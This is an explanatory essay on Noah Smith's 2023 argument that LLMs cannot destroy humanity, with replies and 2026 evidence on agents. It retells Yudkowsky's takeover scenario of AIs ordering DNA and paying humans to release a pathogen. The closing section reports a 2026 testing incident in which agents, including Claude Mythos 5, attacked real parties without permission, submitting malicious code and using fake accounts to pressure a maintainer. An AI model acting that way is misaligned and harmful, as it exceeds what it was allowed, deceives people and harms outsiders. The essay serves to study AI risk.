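# Noah Smith's "LLMs are not going to destroy the human race": the 2023 argument, the replies and Smith's later revision

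## What Smith argued in March 2023

In the essay *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economist and blogger Noah Smith concludes that large language models could not end humanity. The essay appeared on the Substack newsletter Noahpinion on or just before 8 March 2023, the date of its first reader comments, and about a week before OpenAI released GPT-4.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then generate text, code and other sequences. A chatbot is a program that lets a person converse with an LLM. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in every domain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

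Smith is a blogger, not an AI researcher. In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he says he studied physics in college and economics in graduate school at Michigan, then worked as an assistant professor of finance at Stony Brook and a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, which he left in late 2021 to blog full time. He describes Noahpinion as explicitly techno-optimist, meaning that he expects new technology to matter more than most people realise and usually to do good.

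OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Microsoft then added a chat mode, codenamed Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a week of moody and passive-aggressive replies from Sydney, including a confession of love to a *New York Times* reporter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #1* that people who had never worried about AI before "are now freaking out". On 20 February 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview with a writer who has long argued that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

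Smith names Yudkowsky as the most prominent of the alarmed, but notes that Yudkowsky would not call the chatbots of the time the superintelligences that will destroy us. Smith is responding to a wider feeling, prompted by the new chatbots, that the day of destruction was near. Readers soon objected that hardly anyone held the view that the title rejects. Smith usually complains that prophets of doom distract from real threats, but he does not do so here, because so few people believed that chatbots would kill everyone, and those few had already been worrying about AI for years. He also does not expect their fears to slow the field down, and thinks critics concerned with algorithmic racism are much more likely to do that. He says he is writing because it is fun and because he is right, and he hopes to calm a few nerves. He later added a link to a post by Rohit Krishnan, which he said put the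 same ideas much better.

Smith argues first that LLMs are a different kind of thing from the AGI that people had worried about for decades, and second that even a powerful LLM has no plausible way to end humanity. He intends the second argument to hold even if the first is partly wrong and LLMs somehow become autonomous (able to act for long stretches without a human directing each step).

### LLMs are not AGI

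Smith begins by arguing that people fear AGI because nobody can predict something much smarter than themselves, just as his pet rabbits cannot predict him when he takes them to the vet. A superintelligence might decide to exterminate humanity, or it might prefer to smoke weed and play Xbox, and he sees no way to know the probability of either. The risk is therefore both existential and impossible to estimate, which makes it very unsettling to think about. He thinks that by early 2023 people had taken this reasoning about a hypothetical machine and applied it, more or less automatically, to a real one.

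Whether they were entitled to do so depends on how much the real machine resembles the hypothetical one, so Smith needs some idea of what AGI is. People usually define it by a checklist of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning. He finds this unhelpful because the items are vague themselves, and a dispute about whether some program counts as an AGI soon becomes an old philosophical dispute about what it means to reason. He asks instead how people arrived at the concept. They looked at humans, decided that humans were general intelligences, and imagined a machine that could do everything humans do, but better. Because the machine was a computer program, they also imagined it controlling whatever computers control. Hal 9000 and Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, came out of this way of thinking.

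Smith warned that people who picture AGI as an improved human will test programs for intelligence the way they test each other. When you meet someone new, you judge how clever they are by talking to them. If they seem sharp and well informed, you assume that they could also learn physics, tell fact from fiction and act in their own long-term interest. This works with people because human abilities go together, so seeing a few of them is usually enough to infer the rest.

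AI systems had never had the full set of human abilities. Smith calls them "fundamentally alien" because they resemble humans in some respects and are helpless in others. LLMs, he writes, can't do physics, play Go or make art. Other AI programs of the time could play Go and make art, but anyone who wanted those abilities had to bring in engineers to set up a different model. He compares the LLM to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve. Someone who has a good conversation with a program may wrongly assume that there is a human-like intelligence behind it, just as someone who sees the hand may wrongly assume that there is an arm attached.

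Smith uses the gag to explain why fluent conversation is poor evidence of general intelligence in a machine, even though it is decent evidence in a person. The gag doesn't show that LLMs lack the other abilities. For that, Smith relies on the examples of physics, Go and art, which are claims about what the systems of early 2023 could do.

Smith describes one way in which existing AI might lead to AGI. Engineers might combine many separate systems in a single program that could converse, do physics and play Go. They would also need a really good algorithm for deciding which component to use when, and perhaps a way for the program to distinguish reality from fantasy. Smith says that "maybe" the result would be an AGI, but an LLM would be only the component that talks like a human.

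Smith also argues that LLMs lack initiative. The AIs of science fiction think all the time, as people do, so they can decide on their own when to act. An LLM runs its processors only when a human asks it for something. Someone could leave one running permanently, at considerable expense, but Smith doubts this would change much because it is unclear what the model would do besides produce "reams and reams of text".

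Smith thinks spontaneous action depends on the scope of inputs. In his view, humans seem to act unprompted because sights, sounds, conversations and their own thoughts reach them constantly, and any of these can set off an action. An LLM takes in one narrow type of input, and only when humans choose to provide it. Smith accepts that engineers might one day build an autonomous AGI that has many "senses" and is always thinking, but he considers LLMs nowhere near that.

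Smith quotes another writer's disaster scenario in order to reject it. That writer credits Yudkowsky with having "partially sketched out" the story. In it, a group of AIs works together like a terrorist network to destroy the world and escape human control. They break into a banking system and steal millions of dollars. Then, perhaps disguising their email and network addresses as those of a university or a research consortium, they ask a laboratory to synthesise some proteins from DNA. The laboratory believes its customers are ordinary, ethical people and unwittingly builds a super bacterium. The AIs pay another human to release it, and months later half of humanity is dead.

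Yudkowsky had published a similar story in 2022, which Smith later quoted in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). In that version, an AI gets internet access and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades a human who doesn't know an AGI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory that can build self-replicating machines, whereas the story in Smith's essay involves a bacterium. Yudkowsky was describing what "a sufficiently powerful intelligence" could do if it had no wish to spare anyone, and he did not claim that chatbots of the day could do this.

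Smith replies that LLMs can't do most of the things in the story, and neither could any other AI system built by then. An LLM cannot deal with a bank's computers or change its network address unless humans build and train it to do exactly that. The plot requires a machine with many different abilities and the initiative to use them in sequence, and he has just argued that LLMs lack both.

Smith says flatly that LLMs are not AGI. He adds, more tentatively, that it is "not even clear" that they have brought anyone closer to AGI than people were five or ten years earlier.

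### No plausible mechanism

Having said what LLMs are not, Smith grants that they are "something", and a powerful and new something, so that it is still worth asking whether they could cause the fall of humanity without being AGI. He works backwards from the outcome, with a list of ways in which the human race could die within a relatively short time:

- nuclear war
- bioweapons
- other catastrophic weapons or events, such as an asteroid strike
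- mass suicide
- extermination by robots
- a major environmental catastrophe

Smith considers what an LLM could contribute to any item on the list, rather than taking the items one by one. He finds four possibilities: it could control nuclear weapons, control robots, teach people to make weapons, or talk people into destroying themselves. He does not discuss asteroids separately, and he mentions mass suicide and environmental ruin only as things an LLM might persuade people to bring about.

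Smith asks what it would mean to put an LLM in control of nuclear weapons. If the officer with the launch codes asked Bing whether to launch and acted on the answer, he thinks that would be a remarkably silly way to organise nuclear command. He admits that humans do remarkably silly things, but thinks a human is far more likely to launch the missiles without consulting a chatbot. If a government did hand its weapons to an AI, he expects that it would almost certainly choose a quantitative algorithm that takes in data other than text and doesn't output prose. He considers this a risk worth worrying about, but argues that progress in LLMs does not increase it.

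Smith makes a similar argument about killer robots. He argues that a robot does not act by reading and interpreting text unless someone deliberately builds it in a very silly way. An LLM can tell a human to do something, but he says there is "really no way" for it to tell a robot. He also applies a mock principle, named after himself, that covers the nuclear case too. It holds that if a doom scenario requires people to do something extremely foolish with an LLM, those people could already do something foolish that is easier and just as catastrophic, so the LLM adds next to nothing to the danger.

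After dealing with machines, Smith turns to the remaining possibility, what an LLM can do to the people who read its output. He says it could "probably" teach terrorists or rogue states to make weapons of mass destruction. He jokes that he hopes terrorists will try, because chatbots make things up so often that the terrorists would blow themselves up or at least waste their resources. His serious answer assumes that the instructions are correct. The model must then have learned them from the web, books or papers during its training, so a determined search of the literature would have found them too. Smith argues that the LLM is acting as a search engine, and good search engines already exist. Perhaps a terrorist would get an answer twice as fast as with Google, but Smith cannot see that making any difference to existential risk.

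This argument depends on two premises. The first is that a model can only repeat a method that somebody has already written down, so it never supplies the missing piece. The second is that the attacker is persistent enough to find the method unaided, so the model only saves time.

Smith spends the most time on the possibility that an LLM might talk humans into war, terrorism or mass suicide, or into wrecking their environment. He notes that Marvin, the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, occasionally causes death and destruction just by being so gloomy. This route resembles the bacterium story, except that the machine would have to get people to act without any money. Smith accepts that it is technically possible but thinks it unlikely, since an LLM would have to act autonomously in a way that none could at the time. The rest of his argument relies mostly on two general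 claims, neither of which is about how LLMs work.

Smith's first argument is about how fragile human safeguards already are. People talk themselves and each other into self-destructive acts all the time, under the influence of cults, drugs, charismatic despots, online trolling or depression. If such influences could defeat the systems guarding nuclear weapons, dangerous germs or the environment, then some human will eventually bring those systems down whether or not LLMs exist. Smith applies this to the person in the scenario who takes money to release the bacterium. If people would do that for pay, then eventually "some zealot or maniac or despot" will pay them. And if the safeguards can withstand human madness, they can presumably withstand a chatbot's bad influence too. Smith therefore recommends making command-and-control systems robust against human craziness and error over trying to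 slow down AI.

Smith's other general claim is that a rogue LLM could succeed only if destroying humanity were among the very first bad things it persuaded anyone to do. If it began with something smaller, such as telling people to bet all their money on GameStop shares or cut off their left leg, human organisations would hear about it and be on their guard against lying machines. He thinks very little warning would be enough, because people already knew that LLMs are often wrong and can quickly start "acting evil". They would only have to learn that some chatbots do these things spontaneously, which he considers a short step. The claim depends on the early harms being visible and on people drawing the lesson in time.

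Near the end, Smith argues that LLMs only talk, and only when someone tells them to, and that if this is enough to destroy humanity, then "we were never going to make it anyway." The robustness claim also explains this remark, which might otherwise seem dismissive.

Smith limits his reassurance to LLMs. He says that AGI might kill us, although it does not exist yet and may never exist. He also concedes that an autonomous AI with many functions might be able to end humanity without being AGI. He argues that LLMs in March 2023 were not such a system because they lacked autonomy, which he says "we don't know how to confer" upon them.

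## How readers and AI-risk writers replied in 2023

Most direct replies to the essay came from readers in the comments, and Smith answered some of them. No prominent writer on AI risk seems to have published a full rebuttal in March 2023, but several held positions directly relevant to Smith's claims.

### Whether anyone feared the chatbots

Readers' main complaint was that Smith had refuted a view almost nobody held. They wrote that people who worked on AI safety did not expect ChatGPT or Bing to kill everyone. LLMs worried these people because progress was faster than they had expected, large companies were taking risks to get ahead of each other, and developers had trouble controlling their models.

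Smith replied that calling LLMs a "step on the road" assumed that they lie on a single line of intelligence with AGI further along it, which he was trying to deny. He thought LLMs differed from AGI in kind. When another reader said he had ignored what Yudkowsky and others really feared, Smith said he knew their chief concern was AGI. But he had met enough people frightened by the recent progress, and by "Evil Bing", to want to calm them down. He also wanted to say what he thought autonomy was.

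Smith's second answer seems fair, since the frightened people existed. His first covers less than he suggests. If LLMs differ in kind from AGI, fast progress in LLMs doesn't imply fast progress towards AGI. But racing companies and poor control are reasons to worry even if LLMs are nowhere near AGI because, as one reader pointed out, the people developing LLMs are also likely to develop whatever comes next.

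Some readers defended that inference too. They said that confident lists of things AI could not do kept going out of date. For example, nobody had set out to train LLMs to translate, yet larger models translated decently. One reader asked whether sceptics would change their minds if an LLM began to answer physics questions, or would just demand research-level physics instead. Another suggested extending the trend in a straight line, and someone asked what space the line would run through. I think that question captures Smith's point well, and nobody in the thread gave a precise answer.

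Readers also raised opposing views of how LLMs would affect funding for AI research. One thought LLMs still lacked general intelligence and agency, but had moved a rough guess for AGI's arrival from 2070 to 2050 because LLMs were bringing investment into the whole field. Another recalled that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought LLMs might be a dead end that would divert money from approaches that could work.

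Smith told his critics that AGI was still too science-fictional for anyone to reach solid conclusions about it. A reader answered that this was the problem, since people who can't estimate a risk can't rule out that it is above ten percent. This reply is hard to dismiss because Smith himself says in the essay that nobody can know the probability.

### Tools and robots

Other readers cited papers against Smith's claims about what LLMs could do. The most important was Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in February 2023. It describes a language model that learned to call other programs, including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. The researchers had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left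 in, so it learned which tool to use, when to use it and what to send it.

Smith had said that a program made of many components would need an algorithm to choose between them. In Toolformer, the LLM itself chose which tool to use, though only from a handful of simple ones. The reader who raised Toolformer asked Smith to imagine that some of the tools could write and run code. Smith agreed that it was a step towards the multi-functional AI he had described. Another reader replied that this was how LLMs brought AGI closer. That seems right to the extent that AGI could come from combining components, which Smith had allowed was possible.

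Readers also cited work from 2022 that connected an LLM to a physics simulator and greatly improved its answers to physics questions. This was weaker evidence against Smith because he had already said that engineers could add such abilities. Even a reader who disagreed with him said that attaching a physics engine to an LLM would not be very interesting, but that it would be surprising if an LLM learned physics by itself.

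The robotics papers were more damaging. SayCan, a 2022 Google system, let a robot follow requests in ordinary language. An LLM scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and a second model scored how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill in its current position. The robot then used the skill with the highest combined score. PaLM-E, which Google released two days before the discussion, fed camera images and sensor readings into an LLM along with words, so the same model could process a scene and write a plan for the robot's lower-level controls to follow. Microsoft had also got an LLM to write control code for a real drone.

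Smith's engineering claim that an LLM cannot tell a robot what to do was therefore already false when he published it. His exception for robots with a very silly design doesn't cover Google's robots. Their engineers had a sensible reason for the design, since an LLM already contains a lot of information about how people do everyday tasks. Still, these robots did simple chores when a person asked, and they did not make extermination by robots any more likely in 2023.

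Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, bears on Smith's claim that humans need to build a different model for each new ability. This single network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its designers converted words, images, button presses and the forces on the robot's joints into one kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict what came next. One reader thought this sounded like a concrete description of AGI, another thought it sounded like a smarter chatbot, and a third said it could not handle situations outside its training. DeepMind's researchers hoped that larger versions would adapt to new tasks with little extra data, but Gato itself showed breadth more than an ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

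### Why people would build autonomous systems

The systems that readers cited mostly waited for instructions, so they did not refute Smith's argument that LLMs lack initiative. One reader who liked this argument nevertheless gave an economic reason to expect LLMs to become more autonomous. The reader argued that an autonomous system is more useful than one that needs supervision, so companies would turn a homework helper into a tutor and then a teacher, and a coding assistant into a research engineer that writes papers on AI. In finance, trading algorithms already acted too fast for people to supervise, sometimes with disastrous results, as in the Flash Crash of 2010.

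The same reader thought the need for human oversight might slow this down for decades, and related it to the Baumol effect. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of costs and limit how fast the economy can grow. But that growing share also makes it more profitable to automate the last human tasks. Someone replying in the thread accepted that growth would stay limited as long as some tasks needed humans. The two largely agreed on the economics, but how long such tasks would remain was still an open question.

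I think this objection weakens Smith's second argument more than his first. His mock principle assumes that only foolish people would connect an LLM to something dangerous. But if autonomy is profitable, competent people will grant it deliberately and a little at a time. The objection gives a reason to expect that many people would try to make LLMs autonomous, but it doesn't explain how they could do it, which Smith said nobody knew.

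OpenAI thought it was worth checking whether GPT-4 could replicate and gather resources on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #4*, which covered the release of GPT-4 the week after Smith's essay, discusses a safety paper in which OpenAI reported that the Alignment Research Center had tested the model for this ability. OpenAI called the risk speculative but said it might become possible with sufficiently advanced systems.

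### Yudkowsky's scenario and the question of mechanism

Yudkowsky's own position was far from the one in Smith's title. In June 2022 he had published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It includes the scenario of DNA orders sent by email. In the later steps, the tiny factory builds artificial bacteria that reproduce using sunlight and elements from the air. The bacteria spread around the world on high-altitude winds, enter people's bloodstreams and strike everyone at the same time. Yudkowsky called this scenario a "lower-bound" model because he thought a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do at least this much and might well find something better.

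In the same list, months before GPT-4's release, Yudkowsky used it as an example of a system too weak to help. He wrote that letting it loose on Twitter to make well-informed arguments "will be cool" but would not stop somebody else from building a system that destroys the world. He also argued that making a weak, safe system achieves little by itself, since a sponge is safe too and other people will still build stronger systems. He could therefore have accepted that the chatbots of 2023 were harmless without changing his conclusion.

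Smith and Yudkowsky also disagreed. Smith found it reassuring that LLMs only talk. Yudkowsky thought that an AI much smarter than humans would probably only need to produce outputs that humans look at, so whether talk is dangerous depends on how capable the AI is. In his scenario, the AI gets people to do the physical work, and in 2026 Smith cited this reliance on human help in defence of his own essay.

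They also disagreed about whether people would get a warning. Smith expected a rogue LLM to cause smaller harms first, which would put people on their guard. Yudkowsky argued that some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, might not appear until systems were already dangerous, and that people would not get a second try after a fatal mistake. Smith's expectation is reasonable for a clumsy system that says bizarre things in public, but it is much less reassuring if the system is clever enough to understand why it should hide such behavior.

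Some readers objected to the biology in these stories. One argued that no intelligence could design a world-ending pathogen from existing data alone, because it would need many new experiments, which would attract suspicion. Another replied that the smallpox genome was already public and that enough computing power might replace some experiments. Neither had evidence that settled the matter, but the first reader pointed to a practical obstacle that is easy to leave out of a story about emailing a DNA sequence.

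Mowshowitz gave a more general answer to people who doubt a particular mechanism in the part of *AI #4* on arguments he considered bad, which discusses LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker but not Smith. He complained about people who find nanotechnology implausible and conclude that AI is harmless. He thought nanotechnology was possible, but said that if it wasn't, an AI much smarter than humans would use another method, perhaps one that no human had considered. He argued that the discussion gets nowhere if a critic rejects each example for sounding strange and then asks for another.

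This answer makes the fear very hard to test. One of Smith's readers compared it to refusing to open the blinds because a sniper might be outside, and asked for a reasonable argument for how existing systems could lead to a dangerous AGI. Another replied that precautions make sense if the chance of AGI within a century is above ten percent, and that nobody can describe the route to a scientific advance beforehand, or somebody would already have taken it. Mowshowitz's answer is also weaker against Smith than against people who deny the danger of superintelligence, because it relies on the AI being much smarter than its critics, and Smith was discussing systems that he thought were not.

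Smith's list left out at least one route that required neither such intelligence nor control over nuclear weapons. A reader who recommended a book on cyberattacks against nuclear systems thought hackers probably could not fire the weapons directly, but might fake an incoming attack and provoke a real response. The precedent was an Israeli operation that fed false information to Syria's air defences during an air strike.

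### Agreeing about LLMs and still fearing AGI

Some people who feared AGI accepted nearly all of Smith's first argument. The blogger Sarah Constantin, for instance, thought AGI would kill everyone by default but doubted that bigger LLMs would produce it soon.

A stronger version of this position held that LLMs provide almost no evidence about AGI. The traditional arguments about AI risk concern systems that model the world, pursue goals in it and can plot in secret, as humans can. If LLMs can't do this, they are safe even at a thousand times the size, but the same limitation prevents them from making great discoveries on their own, and the leading companies want to remove it. On this view, the danger is that engineers learn to think of LLMs as safe, make what looks like a small change to the design, and don't notice that their reasons for confidence no longer apply.

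This is compatible with most of what Smith wrote, since he conceded that AGI might kill us, but it makes his conclusion much less comforting. Critics of the position doubted that the two kinds of system were so separate. They thought a program built around an LLM might plan by writing out its reasoning in words, and so automate research even if the model could do little hidden planning. In that case, experiments on LLMs would provide useful evidence about AGI, and people might be able to read the plans.

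### Smith's allies and the Strange equation

Many readers agreed with Smith. Some said that LLMs had crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge) but not fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through new problems). One reader went further than Smith and argued that even an AGI could not wipe out humanity with anything on his list except an asteroid, because people are so hard to eliminate.

Rohit Krishnan, whose writing Smith recommended at the end of the essay, offered a more systematic case. He set it out in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, though it is uncertain whether this is the post that Smith linked. Krishnan shared Smith's view that ChatGPT was entirely reactive, but his subject was future AGI. His model was the Drake equation of 1961, with which the astrophysicist Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by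 multiplying a series of factors. Krishnan's "Strange equation" does the same for a catastrophic AI:

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The factors are the probabilities that the AI:

- has real intelligence (I)
- is agentic, with goals of its own (A1)
- is able to act in the world (A2)
- is uncontrollable (U1)
- is unique, with no competitors of its kind (U2)
- has an alien morality (A3)
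- is self-improving (S)
- is deceptive (D)
- develops fast (F)

As an illustration, if each of the nine factors has a probability of 50%, the combined probability is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. If each is 80%, it is about 13%. Nine fairly likely conditions can therefore have a low combined probability, and modest increases in all of them can make it more than sixty times as high.

Krishnan treated the factors as independent because an AI could have one without another, such as being deceptive without being uncontrollable. But two factors are independent only if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, and a deceptive AI is surely harder to control. Krishnan partly dealt with this by suggesting that people keep the other factors in mind when they choose each number. The multiplication is valid if they do this consistently and estimate each factor on the assumption that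 the earlier ones hold.

A more serious problem is that a catastrophe may not need all nine factors. A commenter on the Manifold Markets page *Which "Scary AI Equation" will become the most well-known equivalent*, where people could bet on whether Krishnan's formula would catch on, objected that some are clearly unnecessary. For instance, several AIs might cause a disaster together, and an AI might be dangerous without improving itself. Removing those two factors from the 50% example raises the result to 1 in 128, or about 0.8%.

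Krishnan's estimate was much lower than most others. He had started out thinking worries about AI safety seemed silly, but said that listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people who worried about it. He still thought people would solve the problem only by experimenting with AI tools as they built them. Yudkowsky expected that method to end in a mistake that killed everyone.

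## How the essay's claims compare with what models could do by 2026

In March 2023, Smith could not see what an LLM left running would do besides produce more text. Engineers have since connected LLMs to programs that carry out the commands in that text, and they let the two run together until the job is done.

### How text becomes action

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, define an agent as an LLM plus a "harness", which is the program that gives the model access to tools. Suppose that a small piece of software calculates the average of a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty, and someone asks an agent to fix it:

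1. The harness sends the model the request, along with a list of the commands it can run and the format for requesting them.
2. The model generates a line of text in that format, asking to run the software's tests.
3. The harness recognises the format, runs the tests and adds the results to the text. They include an error message about dividing by zero.
4. The model receives the longer text and generates a request to open the file that contains the faulty line. The harness adds the file's contents.
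5. The model generates a new line that checks whether the list is empty. The harness saves the change and, when the model requests it, runs the tests again.
6. The tests pass. The model generates a short summary with no command in it, and the loop stops.

The model only generates text here, as Smith said, but the person gave a single instruction, and everything after that followed from the model's outputs and their results. The loop also supplies the steady stream of inputs that Smith thought spontaneous action required, because each action returns a new input that can prompt another action. Toolformer had already shown in February 2023 that a model could learn when to call a tool, and agents extend this to long chains of calls.

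An agent can process a lot of text in this loop. When Chandra and colleagues gave 50 physics problems to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model took in about 36 million tokens (short chunks of text) and generated about 0.9 million. The input was much longer than the original questions because the agent also read web pages and the output of its own scripts, and a harness typically resends the earlier text in every round.

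Code suited this development because it is a language, and LLMs could learn it from the huge amount of it online. People can also verify whether code works, an advantage over ordinary prose that Smith admitted in 2026 he should have noticed. Developers use this in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer tests each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat the process at enormous scale. They have no equally easy way to test whether a decision is wise.

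In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a pattern that fits this explanation. Progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly concerned programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It had not sped up in the same way on a benchmark that gave models no external tools, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data on that benchmark to be confident. The group warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

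### Physics

Smith wrote that LLMs can't do physics. To see how far agents had come by October 2026, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise in their own fields. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer.

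One problem involves a black hole calculation that physicists had published for five dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents found the right paper but used its formulas without adapting them.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without hints, at an average cost of about $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download, solved 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong, but each time the error was in the human expert's solution.

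They also ran the test without web search, which is a better check on Smith's claim. The agents could still write and run calculations, but any knowledge of physics had to come from the model. Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems. One of Smith's readers said in 2023 that it would be surprising if an LLM learned physics by itself, and this result is close to what that reader described. Each agent attempted the full set only once in each condition, so small differences between scores mean little. Some specialists had used AI to solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked.

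Models showed similar ability on another test, in quantum field theory. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes 75 problems on which the best of 39 models scored above 95%. But models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that did not support it, so Smith's warning about the fake hand in the sleeve still applies to a model's explanation of its own answer.

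These tests cover only calculation, which is one part of physics. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as extending existing results with known techniques. Their impression, which they could not quantify, was that agents were poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard.

### Acting without a human at every step

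Smith said that nobody knew how to make LLMs autonomous. The evaluation organisation METR measures something close to this with its "time horizon", which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have an agent attempt the tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

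P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

A model's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete by how long they would take a person. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At 27 hours, people can hand over a job worth several working days with one instruction and have about an even chance of success, and the model may finish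 much faster than a person would.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. With the required success rate set at 80% instead of 50%, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam's comparison implies that the best models of September 2026 could reliably do tasks that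 take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam lacked direct METR measurements for this comparison and instead converted scores from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but other evidence suggests that it exists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

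Smith was therefore wrong to treat autonomy as out of reach, but his doubts about initiative hold up better, because a person still usually starts the agent and chooses its goal. The bacterium plot he rejected would also require many decisions that can't be tested along the way, and agents are weakest at that kind of work.

### Robots

The agent loop helps explain how systems such as PaLM-E could already direct robots in 2023. If a machine accepts commands from a computer, a harness can send it a model's commands and return its sensor readings to the model as new input.

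Engineers have also built models that control a robot more directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a version of Gemini that takes camera images and a request in ordinary language and outputs the robot's movements. After extra training, it could fold an origami fox. This is still very far from being able to hunt people down. Smith wrote in 2026 that robotics was "still fairly rudimentary" and that AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world for years. His explanation of why robots were harmless has failed, but his conclusion that LLMs would not use robots to exterminate anyone in the near future still looks reasonable.

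### Knowledge about weapons

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 gives a reason to doubt Smith's comparison of LLMs to search engines. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and two universities consulted virologists to write difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

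The virologists were allowed to search the internet, so they had the tool that Smith considered equivalent to an LLM. Much of what the test measures is practical knowledge that experts pick up in the lab and rarely write down in one place. A model that can combine scattered information to diagnose a particular failure does more than find an existing page.

But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either LLMs or only the internet for a series of laboratory tasks. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that LLMs made success on a typical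 task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than double the success rate.

This result supports Smith more than the test scores do. The novices had the kind of help that people worried about, and most still failed. However, the trial used mid-2025 models, and agents improved a great deal in the following year. It also measured how novices performed on average, whereas Smith's argument concerns a determined attacker, who might use the same help more effectively.

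### Whether small harms put people on guard

In 2026 a series of incidents tested Smith's expectation that small harms would come first and put people on their guard.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, evaluates models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026. AISI had been giving agents a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to see what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved.

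In the worst incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. The person who started the agent had asked it only to solve the challenge, not to attack a stranger. The incident is a serious problem for Smith's remark that LLMs only talk, and only when someone tells them to.

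AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why it had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded in its written reasoning, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, which suggests that honest mistakes don't fully explain the attacks. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. The researchers saw similar but less prominent behaviour in other companies' models.

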